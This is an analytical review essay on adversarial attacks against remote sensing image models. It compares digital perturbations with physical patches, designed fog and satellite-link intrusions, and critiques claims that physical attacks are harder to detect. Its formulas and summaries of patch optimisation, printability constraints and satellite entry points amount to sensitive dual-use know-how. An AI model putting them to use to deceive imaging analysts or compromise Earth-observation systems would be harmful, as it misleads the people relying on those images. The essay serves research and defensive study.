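# Physical adversarial attacks on remote sensing images, and whether they are harder to detect than digital ones

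## How a remote sensing image is made, and where an attack can enter

Remote sensing means measuring the Earth's surface from a distance, usually from a satellite, an aircraft or a drone. The instruments record reflected sunlight, heat or radar echoes, and people use the images to map land, watch crops, assess flood damage and count aircraft on foreign airfields. Satellites produce more images than analysts can look at, so machine-learning models process many of them first. Some of these models give a whole scene one label, such as "crop field" or "hospital". Others are object detectors, which mark the position of each vehicle or ship.

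An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) give the example of a high-resolution picture of an aeroplane in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*. AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, labels the picture "Airplane". After a slight change to the pixels, the picture looks the same to a person, but AlexNet labels it "Runway" with high confidence.

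Finding such a change amounts to running training in reverse. Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output for an image $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is a cap on its size, which attackers usually set low enough that nobody sees the change. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest way to get an approximate solution, takes a single step:

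$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

For every pixel value, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then shifts it by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Each shift alone has almost no effect, but even a small colour image of 229 by 229 pixels has more than 157,000 values, and the effects of the shifts add up. Xu and colleagues reproduce a case in which a perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.04$ left a classifier with an overall accuracy of 35% on a hyperspectral image, which records many narrow wavelength bands.

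All of this assumes the attacker can write to the file. A satellite image goes through many steps before it becomes a file, and an attacker can interfere with most of them.

### Along the imaging chain

The imaging chain begins with the scene, where sunlight strikes surfaces such as a roof, a field or a wing, and each reflects some wavelengths more than others. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker could change the scene by adding or removing materials, or by altering the texture of a surface. The attacker is limited to what real materials reflect. This limit is stricter for a multispectral image, which records several bands, some of them invisible to the eye, because a paint that gives the right value in one band may give the wrong one in another.

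Each pixel covers a fixed width of ground, called the ground sample distance (GSD). At a GSD of half a metre, an airliner 40 metres long spans 80 pixels, and any painted detail much smaller than half a metre blurs into its surroundings. Czaja and colleagues point out that a satellite passes over the same place on a regular schedule, usually every several days, and that vegetation, weather and human activity change in between. A pattern that fools the model on one pass may therefore fail on the next.

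Light then crosses the atmosphere, where haze, cloud and the angle of the sun alter it. An attack could also enter here. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches for fog patterns that cause classification errors.

The next places an attack can enter are the optics and the sensor. An attacker who shines a light into a telescope adds to the measurement without touching the scene. Similarly, an attacker can send a false radio signal into the antenna of a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR records echoes along the platform's path, and a processor then combines them into an image, so the false signal enters the measurement before there is an image to inspect.

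Once the sensor has recorded the data, an attack becomes a computer security problem. *Securing Satellite Link Segment* (2024) lists the openings in each component of an Earth observation satellite in low orbit. An intruder could make the camera photograph the wrong place, or take the picture at the wrong time, by injecting false commands into the image schedule or disturbing the propulsion system. An intruder who compromised the payload could reach the camera, its storage and the on-board image processing. An attacker could also block the downlink, the radio transmission that brings the data to Earth.

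Few of these are adversarial perturbations. A satellite with a false schedule takes an unaltered picture of the wrong place. *Space Cybersecurity Testbed* (2025) describes a threat model in which a rogue transmitter with the right frequency, timing, power, angle and polarisation jams the downlink and keeps the ground station from receiving data. The operator then has no image for a model to misread, and can tell that the data is missing. However, an intruder with access to on-board storage or processing could in principle change pixel values and let the satellite send the altered image to the ground as usual.

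The last link is the ground segment, where computers calibrate the data, fit it to a map, cut it into tiles and pass it to a model. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) lists stolen credentials, malware, social engineering and exposed services among the ways in, and training data, storage systems and models among the things an intruder might reach. An attacker can also reach a satellite through a ground station. The testbed paper describes the case of Terra, an Earth observation satellite. Forensic analysts concluded that an attacker had seized control of its bus, the platform that carries the instruments, through an internet connection used to share payload data at the SvalSat ground station. The case involved control of a spacecraft, not altered images, but it suggests that the ground segment is more than a theoretical entry point.

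An attacker at the end of the imaging chain can set every pixel to an exact value, but must first break into a computer. An attacker at the start can paint a roof without hacking anything, but the air, lens, sensor and calibration software all alter the pattern before it reaches a model.

### Digital and physical attacks

*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) separates physical from digital attacks at the point where the image is recorded. A physical attack manipulates the actual targets or the imaging process, while a digital attack changes the pixel values of data the imaging device has already captured. By this definition, editing an image in the satellite's memory is a digital attack, even though it happens in orbit.

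The two kinds of attack usually differ in form as well. The digital perturbation in the aeroplane example is small and covers the whole image. Mei and colleagues argue that this kind of change fails outside the computer, because a perturbation too faint for people to see tends to be too faint for the imaging device to pick up. Physical attackers mostly turn to the adversarial patch, a confined and usually visible pattern on or near the object. Its formula replaces pixels where the digital one adds to them:

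$$x^* = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch $p$ lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the image stays exactly as it was. Inside it nothing of the original survives, and no $\epsilon$ limits how different the patch may look. Designers control its appearance by other means, which Mei and colleagues write as a sum of penalties that the optimiser minimises:

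$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{tv} + \beta L_{nps} + \gamma L_{cam}$$

$L_{adv}$ measures how well the patch fools the model. $L_{tv}$ penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not resolve, and $L_{nps}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Designers add a camouflage term, $L_{cam}$, because optimised patches often have vivid colours and strange patterns. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much effectiveness they give up for a patch that prints well and blends in.

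Researchers routinely evaluate the patch formula on stored images without printing anything, and they often describe the result as a physical attack. It is only a simulation of one, because no camera has captured the pattern through the atmosphere. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from overlooking this distinction.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The fast gradient sign method is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients, which only someone with access to the model's structure and parameters can calculate. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, and Mei and colleagues describe two alternatives. The attacker can build a substitute model and attack that, hoping that the same perturbation will also work on the real target, which is called transfer. Or the attacker can send the target many queries and estimate its gradients from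 the outputs. Grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge. Recent work on transfer extends to vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them in words. *GeoThreat* (2026) targets models of this type that interpret remote sensing images.

Whether an attack is white-box or black-box is independent of whether it is digital or physical. An attacker with full access to a model can use it to design a patch and then print the patch, while a digital attacker may know nothing about the model. *ColorFD* (2026) presents an attack on object detectors that is both black-box and physical.

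### The claim that physical attacks are less perceptible

In *Responsible AI for Earth Observation*, a broad review of ethics and security in the field, Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between altering data and interfering with imaging. They state that physical attacks are "more imperceptible" because the perturbation enters during the imaging process. If they are right, the attacks that need no break-in would also be the ones that operators are least likely to catch.

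The passage itself contains little support for the claim. Its example of a digital attack comes from work on self-driving cars, so it does not compare digital and physical attacks within remote sensing. Its example of a physical attack is a patch, from *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which attacked the detection of objects of various sizes in photographs taken by a small drone at heights of 25 to 120 metres. A patch may well fool an object detector from that height, but it is an odd example of an imperceptible change.

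For the claim itself, Ghamisi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Czaja and colleagues, which describes its own experiments as "purely digital". Czaja and colleagues overlaid opaque square patches on stored satellite images, measured how often a classifier erred, and closed by noting an "obvious need to validate digital experiments physically". They also concluded that subtle changes to an entire satellite image are implausible in the physical world because the scenes are so large, and they expected practical attacks to alter a few regions of modest size. The closest they come to supporting the claim is saying that one patch, which they had optimised to blend with the edges and shadows of a building, looks "reasonably subtle". That is their opinion of one simulated picture, and they do not compare it with a digital perturbation.

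Xu and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2024 review, had earlier cited the same paper for the point that physical attacks are hard to design when the viewpoint varies and the scene changes over time, which is the better reading of it.

The claim that physical attacks are harder to detect may be true despite its poor citation, but other specialists say the opposite. Mei and colleagues write that the small pixel changes of digital attacks are hard to notice, and that making a physical attack unobtrusive is a challenge. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, go further, calling most existing methods "easily perceptible to the human eye" in physical use. The two papers are not fully independent, since Mei and Lian worked on both. Yan and colleagues also have a reason to stress how conspicuous earlier attacks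 were, because they are introducing a better-concealed one. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey from outside that group, lists a trade-off between effectiveness and concealment among the persistent problems of physical attacks. All of these are general statements about the field, not measurements of what observers notice.

### Three meanings of "detect"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "imperceptible", which suggests that a human eye can't see the perturbation. But the reason Ghamisi and colleagues give is about where in the chain the perturbation enters. That has no obvious effect on whether a person can see it, though it strongly affects whether the file shows signs of tampering. People who call an attack hard to detect may mean that nobody notices it, that no software flags it, or that the file passes as authentic.

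Noticing an attack means that a person sees it, either an analyst who spots a strange texture on a roof in the image or a neighbour who sees the roof itself. How likely this is depends on the size and colours of the pattern, on the GSD, and on whether anyone looks at the image before a model processes it.

An attack detector flags images that it judges to have been manipulated or to carry an adversarial perturbation. (It is different from an object detector, which looks for ships and vehicles.) Some attack detectors monitor the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues describe one that uses a separate confidence threshold for each class, because the wrong labels that adversarial images produce are not random. Another uses an "energy" score, which differs between adversarial and original images. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu,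 Ghamisi and Xu, 2023) describes a further approach, in which an additional network finds adversarial examples and removes them from the dataset. These tools could detect changes that people can't see, but they could also miss obvious ones.

An integrity check, such as a digital signature, tests a file's authenticity by establishing whether it has changed since someone recorded or signed it. The check does not assess what the image shows, and a pattern that was on a roof when the satellite passed over is already in the original file, so the check cannot detect it.

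Which attack is easier to detect can depend on which of these meanings is used. A garish patch on a warehouse roof, if it is large enough to resolve from orbit, is visible to anyone who opens the image, but the file passes every integrity check. Now take the aeroplane that became a runway, and suppose that an intruder edited the image on a ground server after the satellite had signed it. Nobody can see the edit, but the signature no longer matches. The physical attack is therefore easier to detect by eye but harder to detect by signature. Both cases are extreme, and neither shows what an attack detector would do. A physical attack that uses a faint pattern of fog, or a patch only a few pixels wide, might escape the eye as well.

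So the claim needs to be tested separately for each meaning, with different kinds of evidence. Imaging physics limits which patterns can reach the sensor. Software simulations and field trials show whether a pattern fools the model, but not whether it goes unnoticed. Sensor experiments, and interference that satellite operators have observed, show what an attack through the instrument looks like in the finished image. Only tests with human inspectors can settle what people notice. Attack detectors must be tested on both physical and digital attacks to settle what software flags.

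## What imaging physics lets through

A digital perturbation reaches the model $f$ exactly as the attacker designed it, and the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta} L_{adv}(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

A lower $L_{adv}$ means a more successful attack. The bound $\epsilon$ applies to each pixel value separately, and a common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed and photographed images perturbed with bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They stopped at 16 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all.

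A physical attacker's pattern has to leave the computer and come back. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark that compares physical attacks in a simulator, write this as two conversions:

$$\min_{\delta} L_{adv}\big(f(x+\mathcal{T}_{P2D}(\mathcal{T}_{D2P}(\delta))), y\big)$$

The digital-to-physical transform $\mathcal{T}_{D2P}$ turns the file into an object, for example by printing it. The physical-to-digital transform $\mathcal{T}_{P2D}$ turns the object back into pixels and includes the effects of the light, the air, the optics, the sensor and the processing. Only what remains of $\delta$ after both can affect the model. Since a real decal replaces the surface beneath it, $\delta$ here means the difference between the decal and that surface.

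### From file to object

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured one printer's colour error by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median error was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Average chroma, the strength of the colours, fell by about 46%. Brightening a mid-grey by 8/255, a standard size for a digital perturbation, moves it about 3 units, so the typical printing error was nearly five times as large.

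Much of this error is predictable, though, so an attacker can design around it. Shrestha and colleagues fed the measured colours back into the optimiser, which then used only printable colours. In simulation, the resulting patch did better than one with the same settings but an idealised palette against three of six segmentation models (which label every pixel), and worse against two of four object detectors. A limited palette rules out finely graded colours, but it doesn't reliably weaken an attack.

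Combining printability with other constraints reduces attack success much more than printability alone. When Shrestha and colleagues also limited fine detail, smoothed the pattern and kept it close to a reference design, simulated success against one segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. The number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378. Only part of the lost success is due to the limits of printers and cameras, because the pattern was kept close to a reference design to disguise it.

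### Designing for a view nobody has seen yet

The attacker must finish the pattern before knowing the camera's height and angle or the lighting. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance between camera and object "disrupts most attacks severely", because the pixel pattern changes with distance.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation. It optimises the pattern for its average performance over many possible views:

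$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Each $t$ is one set of imaging conditions, such as a ten-degree rotation, slight darkening and some noise. $T$ is the distribution of conditions the attacker expects. The first term rewards a pattern that makes the model output the wrong label $y'$, the second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At each step, the algorithm draws random conditions from $T$, calculates how each part of the pattern affects the result under them, and adjusts the pattern. The effects of a detail that helps from one angle but hurts from the others tend to cancel out.

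The method worked well in tests by Athalye and colleagues. They perturbed 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random changes of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. The model gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, whose perturbations had to work from any side, the average was 83.4%. They also printed a toy turtle that the model labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

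Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions. By their measure of colour difference, the average perturbation was about 100 times as large on the three-dimensional objects as on the flat photographs. The ratio is only a rough guide, because they set $\lambda$ differently in the two experiments. A pattern may also fail under conditions outside $T$, and if $T$ is too broad, no pattern will work at all.

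Satellite operators supply much of what an attacker needs to choose $T$. Each image comes with metadata that includes its GSD, so the attacker knows how large a pattern will appear. Czaja and colleagues used this to scale their simulated patches, and used earlier images of the same place as samples of how it might look next time. Patches 30 to 50 metres wide produced the intended wrong label in 12% to 19% of cases when designed on one image, and in 31% to 53% when designed on four. Some of that gain probably comes from the test, because Czaja and colleagues measured success over the whole sequence of images, including the ones used for the design. Larger patches did better in both sets of experiments.

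### What the air does to a pattern

For a matt surface in daylight, the radiance that reaches the sensor in one wavelength band is approximately

$$I = \tau\,\frac{rE}{\pi} + I_{path}$$

$E$ is the light that falls on the surface, and $r$ is the surface's reflectance, the fraction of that light it reflects. The transmission $\tau$ is the fraction of the reflected light that passes up through the air to the telescope. The path radiance $I_{path}$ is light that the air scatters into the telescope.

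An attacker with paint controls only $r$, and only between 0 and 1. If two neighbouring paints differ in reflectance by $\Delta r$, the path radiance cancels out of the difference between them:

$$\Delta I = \tau\,\frac{\Delta r\,E}{\pi}$$

The air therefore scales the pattern's contrast down by $\tau$ and adds extra light to the dark and bright parts alike. Suppose the dark paint reflects 10% of the light and the bright paint 60%, a ratio of six to one. If 70% of the light gets through, and the extra light equals what a surface with 5% reflectance would send in clear air, the sensor records a ratio of just under four to one. Haze lowers the ratio further. Air also scatters blue light more than red, so the loss differs between bands and the pattern's colours shift.

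Ground software can estimate the path radiance, subtract it and stretch the contrast back. The stretch restores the pattern's average strength but amplifies the sensor's noise by the same factor.

Changes in brightness and contrast alone do little harm to an adversarial perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues made these changes in software to images perturbed with a bound of 16. Fewer than 5% of the perturbations stopped working for two of their three attack methods, and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which come next in the imaging chain, did more damage, disabling 80% to 90% of the perturbations for some methods.

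### Blur, sampling, noise and compression

A simple model of the recorded image $z$ is

$$z = C\big[S(h * I) + n\big]$$

Here $h$ is the blur from the air, the optics and the platform's motion, and the asterisk means that this blur spreads every point of the scene over its neighbours. $S$ samples the result, $n$ is noise, and $C$ is digitisation and compression.

Blur turns fine stripes into an even grey, while a broad shape only gets softer edges. Sampling then reduces everything inside a pixel's footprint to one number per band. The pixel grid falls in a slightly different place on every pass, so a pixel-sized painted square usually straddles two or four pixels.

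Noise hides a faint pattern less effectively when the pattern covers more pixels, because a model combines evidence from many pixels and their random errors partly cancel. A pattern spread over a whole image can therefore survive noise stronger than the pattern, while the same pattern on a few dozen pixels may not. Lossy compression stores fine, faint variation coarsely or discards it, and many digital perturbations consist of such variation. An intruder who edits the image on the ground after decompression avoids all four effects.

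Kurakin and colleagues tested a whole chain of this kind by printing perturbed pictures on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. They then counted how many of the perturbations that fooled the model as files failed to fool it in the photographs. With the fast gradient sign method, 12.5% failed at a bound of 16, 33.3% at 8 and 61.1% at 2. With a subtler method, which builds up the perturbation in small steps towards the model's least likely label, between 72% and 90% failed. Each figure is based on only 102 pictures, but the strongest perturbations clearly survived best.

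These results also count against the strong version of the argument. Mei and colleagues hold that perturbations too faint for people to see tend to be too faint for a camera to capture, yet two thirds of the perturbations at a bound of 8 survived with the simplest method. The conditions made survival easier, though, because the phone pointed almost straight at the page and software cropped each picture and restored it to its original dimensions. The perturbation therefore lined up with the model's pixels much as it had in the file.

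### How much detail a pixel can carry

From the air, many elements of a pattern share one pixel. Shrestha and colleagues, who went on to photograph their printed decal on model vehicles, express this as a band limit:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

The pattern is $s$ metres wide with $R$ elements along each side, $g$ is the GSD, and $\rho$ is the number of elements across one image pixel. Their decal was 2 metres wide with $R = 256$, so each element measured about 8 millimetres. The table shows how the decal would appear in images from three kinds of platform.

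| Platform | GSD | Elements across one pixel ($\rho$) | Width of decal in pixels | Pixels the decal covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at about 40 m | 0.056 m | 7.2 | 35.7 | 1,276 |
| High-resolution commercial satellite | 0.3 m | 38.4 | 6.7 | 44 |
| Sentinel-2, a European mapping satellite | 10 m | 1,280 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A sensor needs at least two pixels to record one dark stripe and one light stripe, so the finest stripes the drone can record are about 7 elements wide, or 5.6 centimetres. The finest the commercial satellite can record are 30 centimetres wide, and the original design of 65,536 elements covers a grid of fewer than 7 by 7 pixels in its image.

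The same number, $\rho$, can be used to estimate how much fine noise shrinks. Each pixel averages $\rho^2$ elements, and if the elements vary independently, their average varies less by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho^2} = \rho$. A perturbation of 8 steps on the 255-step scale would shrink to about 1 step from the drone and 0.2 of a step from the satellite. The satellite value is below the smallest difference an 8-bit image can hold. Neighbouring elements of an adversarial pattern are not fully independent, so the real reduction may be smaller.

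The obvious remedy is to use larger elements. Shrestha and colleagues filter out detail beyond the band limit while they optimise the attack, so that it relies on shapes the camera can record. The attack still weakens sharply with height. In their simulation, with the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal defeated one segmentation model in 69.1% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. The decal was at least 47 pixels wide in the lower range and at most 28 in the higher one. The vehicles also shrank in the image, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lost detail from that of smaller size. It also used only three test vehicles.

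At a GSD of 10 metres there is no pattern left to speak of. The decal fills 4% of a single pixel. If its average reflectance differs from that of the surface beneath by 0.5, a strong contrast, the pixel's reflectance changes by

$$0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

Suppose that pixel values scale linearly with reflectance, from 0 for no reflection to 255 for total reflection. The decal then changes its pixel's value by about 5 steps, before the air and the blur reduce the change, while a digital attacker may change every pixel value in the image by 8 steps. If the decal lies where the corners of four pixels meet, each pixel changes by little more than 1 step.

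A sheet 2.5 metres wide with the same contrast would match the digital bound in one pixel. Matching it in every pixel of a 229 by 229 image would take more than 52,000 such sheets, or 33 hectares of material, each sheet placed correctly within a square 2.3 kilometres across. The result might look like faint noise from orbit, but anyone on the ground would notice it.

### Contrast or extent

A small patch has to make up for all the pixels it cannot touch. If all $n$ values in an image mattered equally and their effects simply added, a patch that changes only $k$ of them would need a contrast of

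$$a = \epsilon\,\frac{n}{k}$$

to have the same total effect as a digital perturbation that shifts every value by $\epsilon$. For a colour image of 229 by 229 pixels and a bound of 8/255, a patch 50 metres wide at a GSD of half a metre changes 30,000 values and would need a contrast of 0.16, where 1 is the difference between black and white. The 2-metre decal at 0.3 metres changes about 133 values and would need a contrast of 37, which no paint can provide.

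Small patches can still work, because pixels on and around the target matter more than the rest, and because large changes affect a model in ways that this sum leaves out. The formula therefore predicts success poorly, but it does explain why designers of physical patches drop the bound $\epsilon$ and use all the contrast they can get. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude that physical attacks need a "large intensity" because a sensor has to capture them.

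### Whether entering early makes an attack imperceptible

A physical attack enters the imaging process earlier than a digital one, so it passes through more steps that weaken it and has to start out stronger. That is a reason to expect physical attacks to be more perceptible, but Ghamisi and colleagues say they are less perceptible because of where they enter.

A digital attacker with full write access can reproduce any image that a physical attack produces by putting the same pixel values into the file. But no arrangement of paint, air and light will produce most of the images that an editor can write. The digital attacker therefore has every physical option and many more, so the least visible digital change that fools a given model can't be more visible in the image than the least visible physical one.

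This comparison covers only the best attacks of each kind, so a clumsy digital edit may be easier to see than a careful decal. It also omits the statistical traces that digital editing leaves in an image file, which a physical attack would not create.

A pattern that is strong on the ground can be faint in the image, as the decal is at 10 metres, but it is then usually faint for both the analyst and the model, because they work from the same recorded data. The exception is a multispectral image, where the analyst's screen shows three bands at a time and the model may use more. A paint that differs from its surroundings only in the infrared could affect the model without appearing in an ordinary colour view. A digital attacker could do the same by editing only the infrared bands.

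Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence for the other side, that an attack can in principle be both robust and faint. Many of their perturbed images looked the same as the originals, yet withstood random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, about three times a bound of 8/255. But the flat images in that experiment never shrank to less than 0.9 of their original size, whereas the 2-metre decal shrinks to about 0.03 of its designed width in pixels when a satellite records it at 0.3 metres per pixel.

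Blur and sampling degrade broad, soft patterns less than fine ones. The fog masks in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* have no fine detail to lose, and they resemble weather, so an analyst might see the fog without suspecting an attack. Attacks through the camera can also avoid the limits on paint. Wei and colleagues list methods that exploit the rolling shutter, a sensor design that reads an image row by row. Light that flickers too fast for people to see can leave stripes in such an image, so a bystander would notice nothing even when the stripes are obvious in the picture.

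## Attacks tested only in software

Most published attacks on remote sensing models have been tested only in software. Mei and colleagues' survey lists 31 attacks, 16 on image classifiers and 15 on object detectors. All 16 attacks on classifiers and 8 of the 15 on object detectors exist only as edits to stored images. Many of these studies make no claims about the physical world. Others call their attack physical, or physically plausible, because the pattern imitates something a scene could contain, such as a painted surface or fog.

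In either kind of study, the scene, the sunlight and the sensor noise are identical with and without the pattern, so any change in the model's output comes from the pattern. Software tests are therefore a good way to find out whether a model has a weakness. But they can't show that anyone could make the pattern out of paint or water droplets, or that it would still work after a real sensor recorded it.

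### Patches on a changing scene

Czaja and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images. Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, so they wanted to know whether one pattern could work every time. Their images came from Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images with 63 labels for buildings and land use. They selected 66 places with at least eight usable images each.

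The attack was a flat, opaque square in the centre of the scene, made of single-colour, half-metre elements. Czaja and colleagues used full knowledge of the classifier to adjust the colours to make the classifier output a label they had chosen, such as "hospital" or "crop field". They then laid the same square over every image of the place, scaled to that image's ground sample distance.

| Width of patch | Images used to design it | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
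|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Patches designed on one image caused many errors, but most of these were not the error the attacker wanted. An opaque square 50 metres wide can hide most of a building, so it might confuse a classifier whatever its colours. Czaja and colleagues report no control of the same size, such as a plain grey square, so nobody can tell how many of the errors in the last column come from the pattern. The largest patch designed on four images made the classifier choose the attacker's label, one of 62, more than half the time. That result is much harder to explain without the pattern, because a grey square would rarely produce that particular label.

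Small differences between images could still defeat a patch. The patch made the classifier label one image of a helipad "office building", but the classifier labeled a very similar image of the same helipad correctly. Success also depended on how many pixels the patch covered. The attack mostly failed on stadiums and amusement parks, probably because the software shrinks every scene to 229 by 229 pixels, so a patch of fixed width covers fewer pixels in a larger scene.

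Most of the simplifications in this test favoured the attacker. Czaja and colleagues left out images with much cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle. They treated the ground as flat and assigned each pixel entirely to either the patch or the scene, though a real pixel at the edge of a patch would mix the two. The images of a place did not line up exactly, so the patch moved a little from one to the next, which worked against the attacker.

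In their survey, Mei and colleagues wrongly classify this attack as "invisible" and spread over the whole image. The patch was opaque and sat in the middle of the scene.

### A designed fog

The attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, which its designers call FogFool, covers the whole image. It starts with Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics for drawing natural textures. The program lays a grid over the image and gives every grid corner a random direction. For each pixel, it calculates how far the pixel lies along the direction of each of the four nearest corners, and blends the four results smoothly. This produces one layer $f$ of soft light and dark areas. FogFool adds up six layers:

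$$C(u,v) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} 2^{-k} f(2^k u, 2^k v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the pixel's coordinates. Each layer has twice as much detail as the one before and half the strength, which gives the broad banks and fine wisps of real fog. The sum is the fog mask $C$, with values between 0 and 1. FogFool lightens the mask to make a fog layer $F$ and mixes that with the image $x$:

$$F = 0.8\,C + 0.2, \qquad x^{*} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,x$$

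The fog therefore supplies 60% of the weight in every pixel and the scene only 40%.

Up to this point the fog is random. To turn it into an attack, the program applies the fast gradient sign method to the mask instead of the image. Each of the 20 steps shifts the mask's values by 1/255, taking into account the directions of earlier steps, and the program then blurs the mask slightly.

These settings limit how much of the fog is adversarial. Twenty steps of 1/255 can change the mask by at most 20/255, and the mask makes up 48% of the final pixel value (0.6 × 0.8). The optimisation therefore changes each pixel by at most about 10/255 compared with the same fog before optimisation. That is close to the usual bound of 8/255 for digital attacks.

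The rest is ordinary fog, which did little harm at this density. The FogFool paper tested fog without the optimisation on eight classifiers, and most kept over 90% of their normal accuracy. This is a good control, and it shows that the classifiers fail because of the optimisation, not poor visibility. FogFool is therefore essentially a smooth digital perturbation of about the usual size, added to mostly harmless fog.

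FogFool's designers tested it on two collections of aerial and satellite scenes. UC Merced has 2,100 images in 21 categories, and NWPU-RESISC45 has 30,800 in 44 categories, excluding "cloud", which they left out because it would overlap with the fog. They attacked the fifth of each collection that had not been used to train the classifiers. With full access to the classifier, FogFool produced the attacker's chosen label in 97.67% of cases on UC Merced and 99.93% on NWPU-RESISC45, averaged over the eight classifiers.

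These figures are high, but digital attacks do just as well. A version of the fast gradient sign method that takes many small steps with momentum reached 99.06% and 99.97%. The paper's tables don't support the claim in its abstract that FogFool is superior in the white-box setting.

The evidence for transfer is stronger for FogFool, which optimised its fog on three classifiers together and then applied it to five others. The table compares its average success on those five with that of the best of seven digital methods.

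| | FogFool | Best digital method |
|---|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 83.74% | 76.25% |
| UC Merced | 51.58% | 50.60% |

FogFool's lead on UC Merced is only about one percentage point, and it comes almost entirely from AlexNet, the oldest of the five classifiers. On EfficientNet, FogFool did worse than all seven digital methods. The comparison is also uneven, because the digital methods usually limit how much they can change the image and FogFool has no such limit.

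The FogFool paper suggests that the fog transfers well because it disturbs broad features that many classifiers rely on. To check this, it used an index from 0 to 1 to measure how similar an attack's effects are inside different classifiers. On NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool scored 0.449 and the best digital method 0.382. On UC Merced, the scores were practically equal, at 0.3944 and 0.3942. The transfer results show the same pattern, with a clear lead for FogFool on NWPU-RESISC45 and almost none on UC Merced.

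### After compression and smoothing

A soft pattern should survive compression better than a fine one. The FogFool paper tested this by saving attacked UC Merced images as JPEG files at quality 50, a fairly strong compression. Against the classifier ResNet50, FogFool's success rate fell from over 96% to 30.1%. The rate for AutoAttack, a strong combination of digital methods, fell to 28.1%, and the rate for projected gradient descent, another standard digital method, fell to 21.6%.

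FogFool came out ahead, but compression cut its success rate by about two thirds. ResNet50 had correctly labelled only about 385 of the 420 test images before the attack, so FogFool's lead over AutoAttack amounts to roughly eight images. The abstract calls FogFool robust against JPEG compression, which seems too strong for this result.

The difference was much clearer with a smoothing method called total variation minimisation, which discards half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the image with as few abrupt changes as possible. After smoothing, 68.3% of FogFool's attacks on the classifier DenseNet121 still worked, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack and 23.8% for projected gradient descent.

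This is the best evidence that a fog-like pattern is hard to filter out. However, the fog cuts the scene's contrast to 40% before the smoothing, and smoothing such a faint scene could cause errors even without an adversarial pattern. The evidence would be stronger with one more control, but FogFool reports no result for ordinary fog after the same smoothing.

### Could anyone make this fog?

FogFool proposes no way to produce the fog in real air. In its outline of the attack, the attacker blends a fog mask with an existing image, so FogFool is a digital attack that imitates weather.

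Reproducing this attack with real fog would be very difficult. The repeated blurring removes most detail finer than a few pixels, but each pixel in UC Merced images covers only about 0.3 metres, so an attacker would have to control the fog to within about a metre across a scene 78 metres wide. They would also have to hold it still while the satellite took the picture, and a light breeze of one metre per second would move the pattern about three pixels in a second.

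Timing is also a problem, because the algorithm calculates the fog from the image, which doesn't exist until the satellite has passed. An attacker could design the fog on an earlier image of the same place, as Czaja and colleagues did with their patches, but the FogFool paper does not test whether fog designed on one image works on another.

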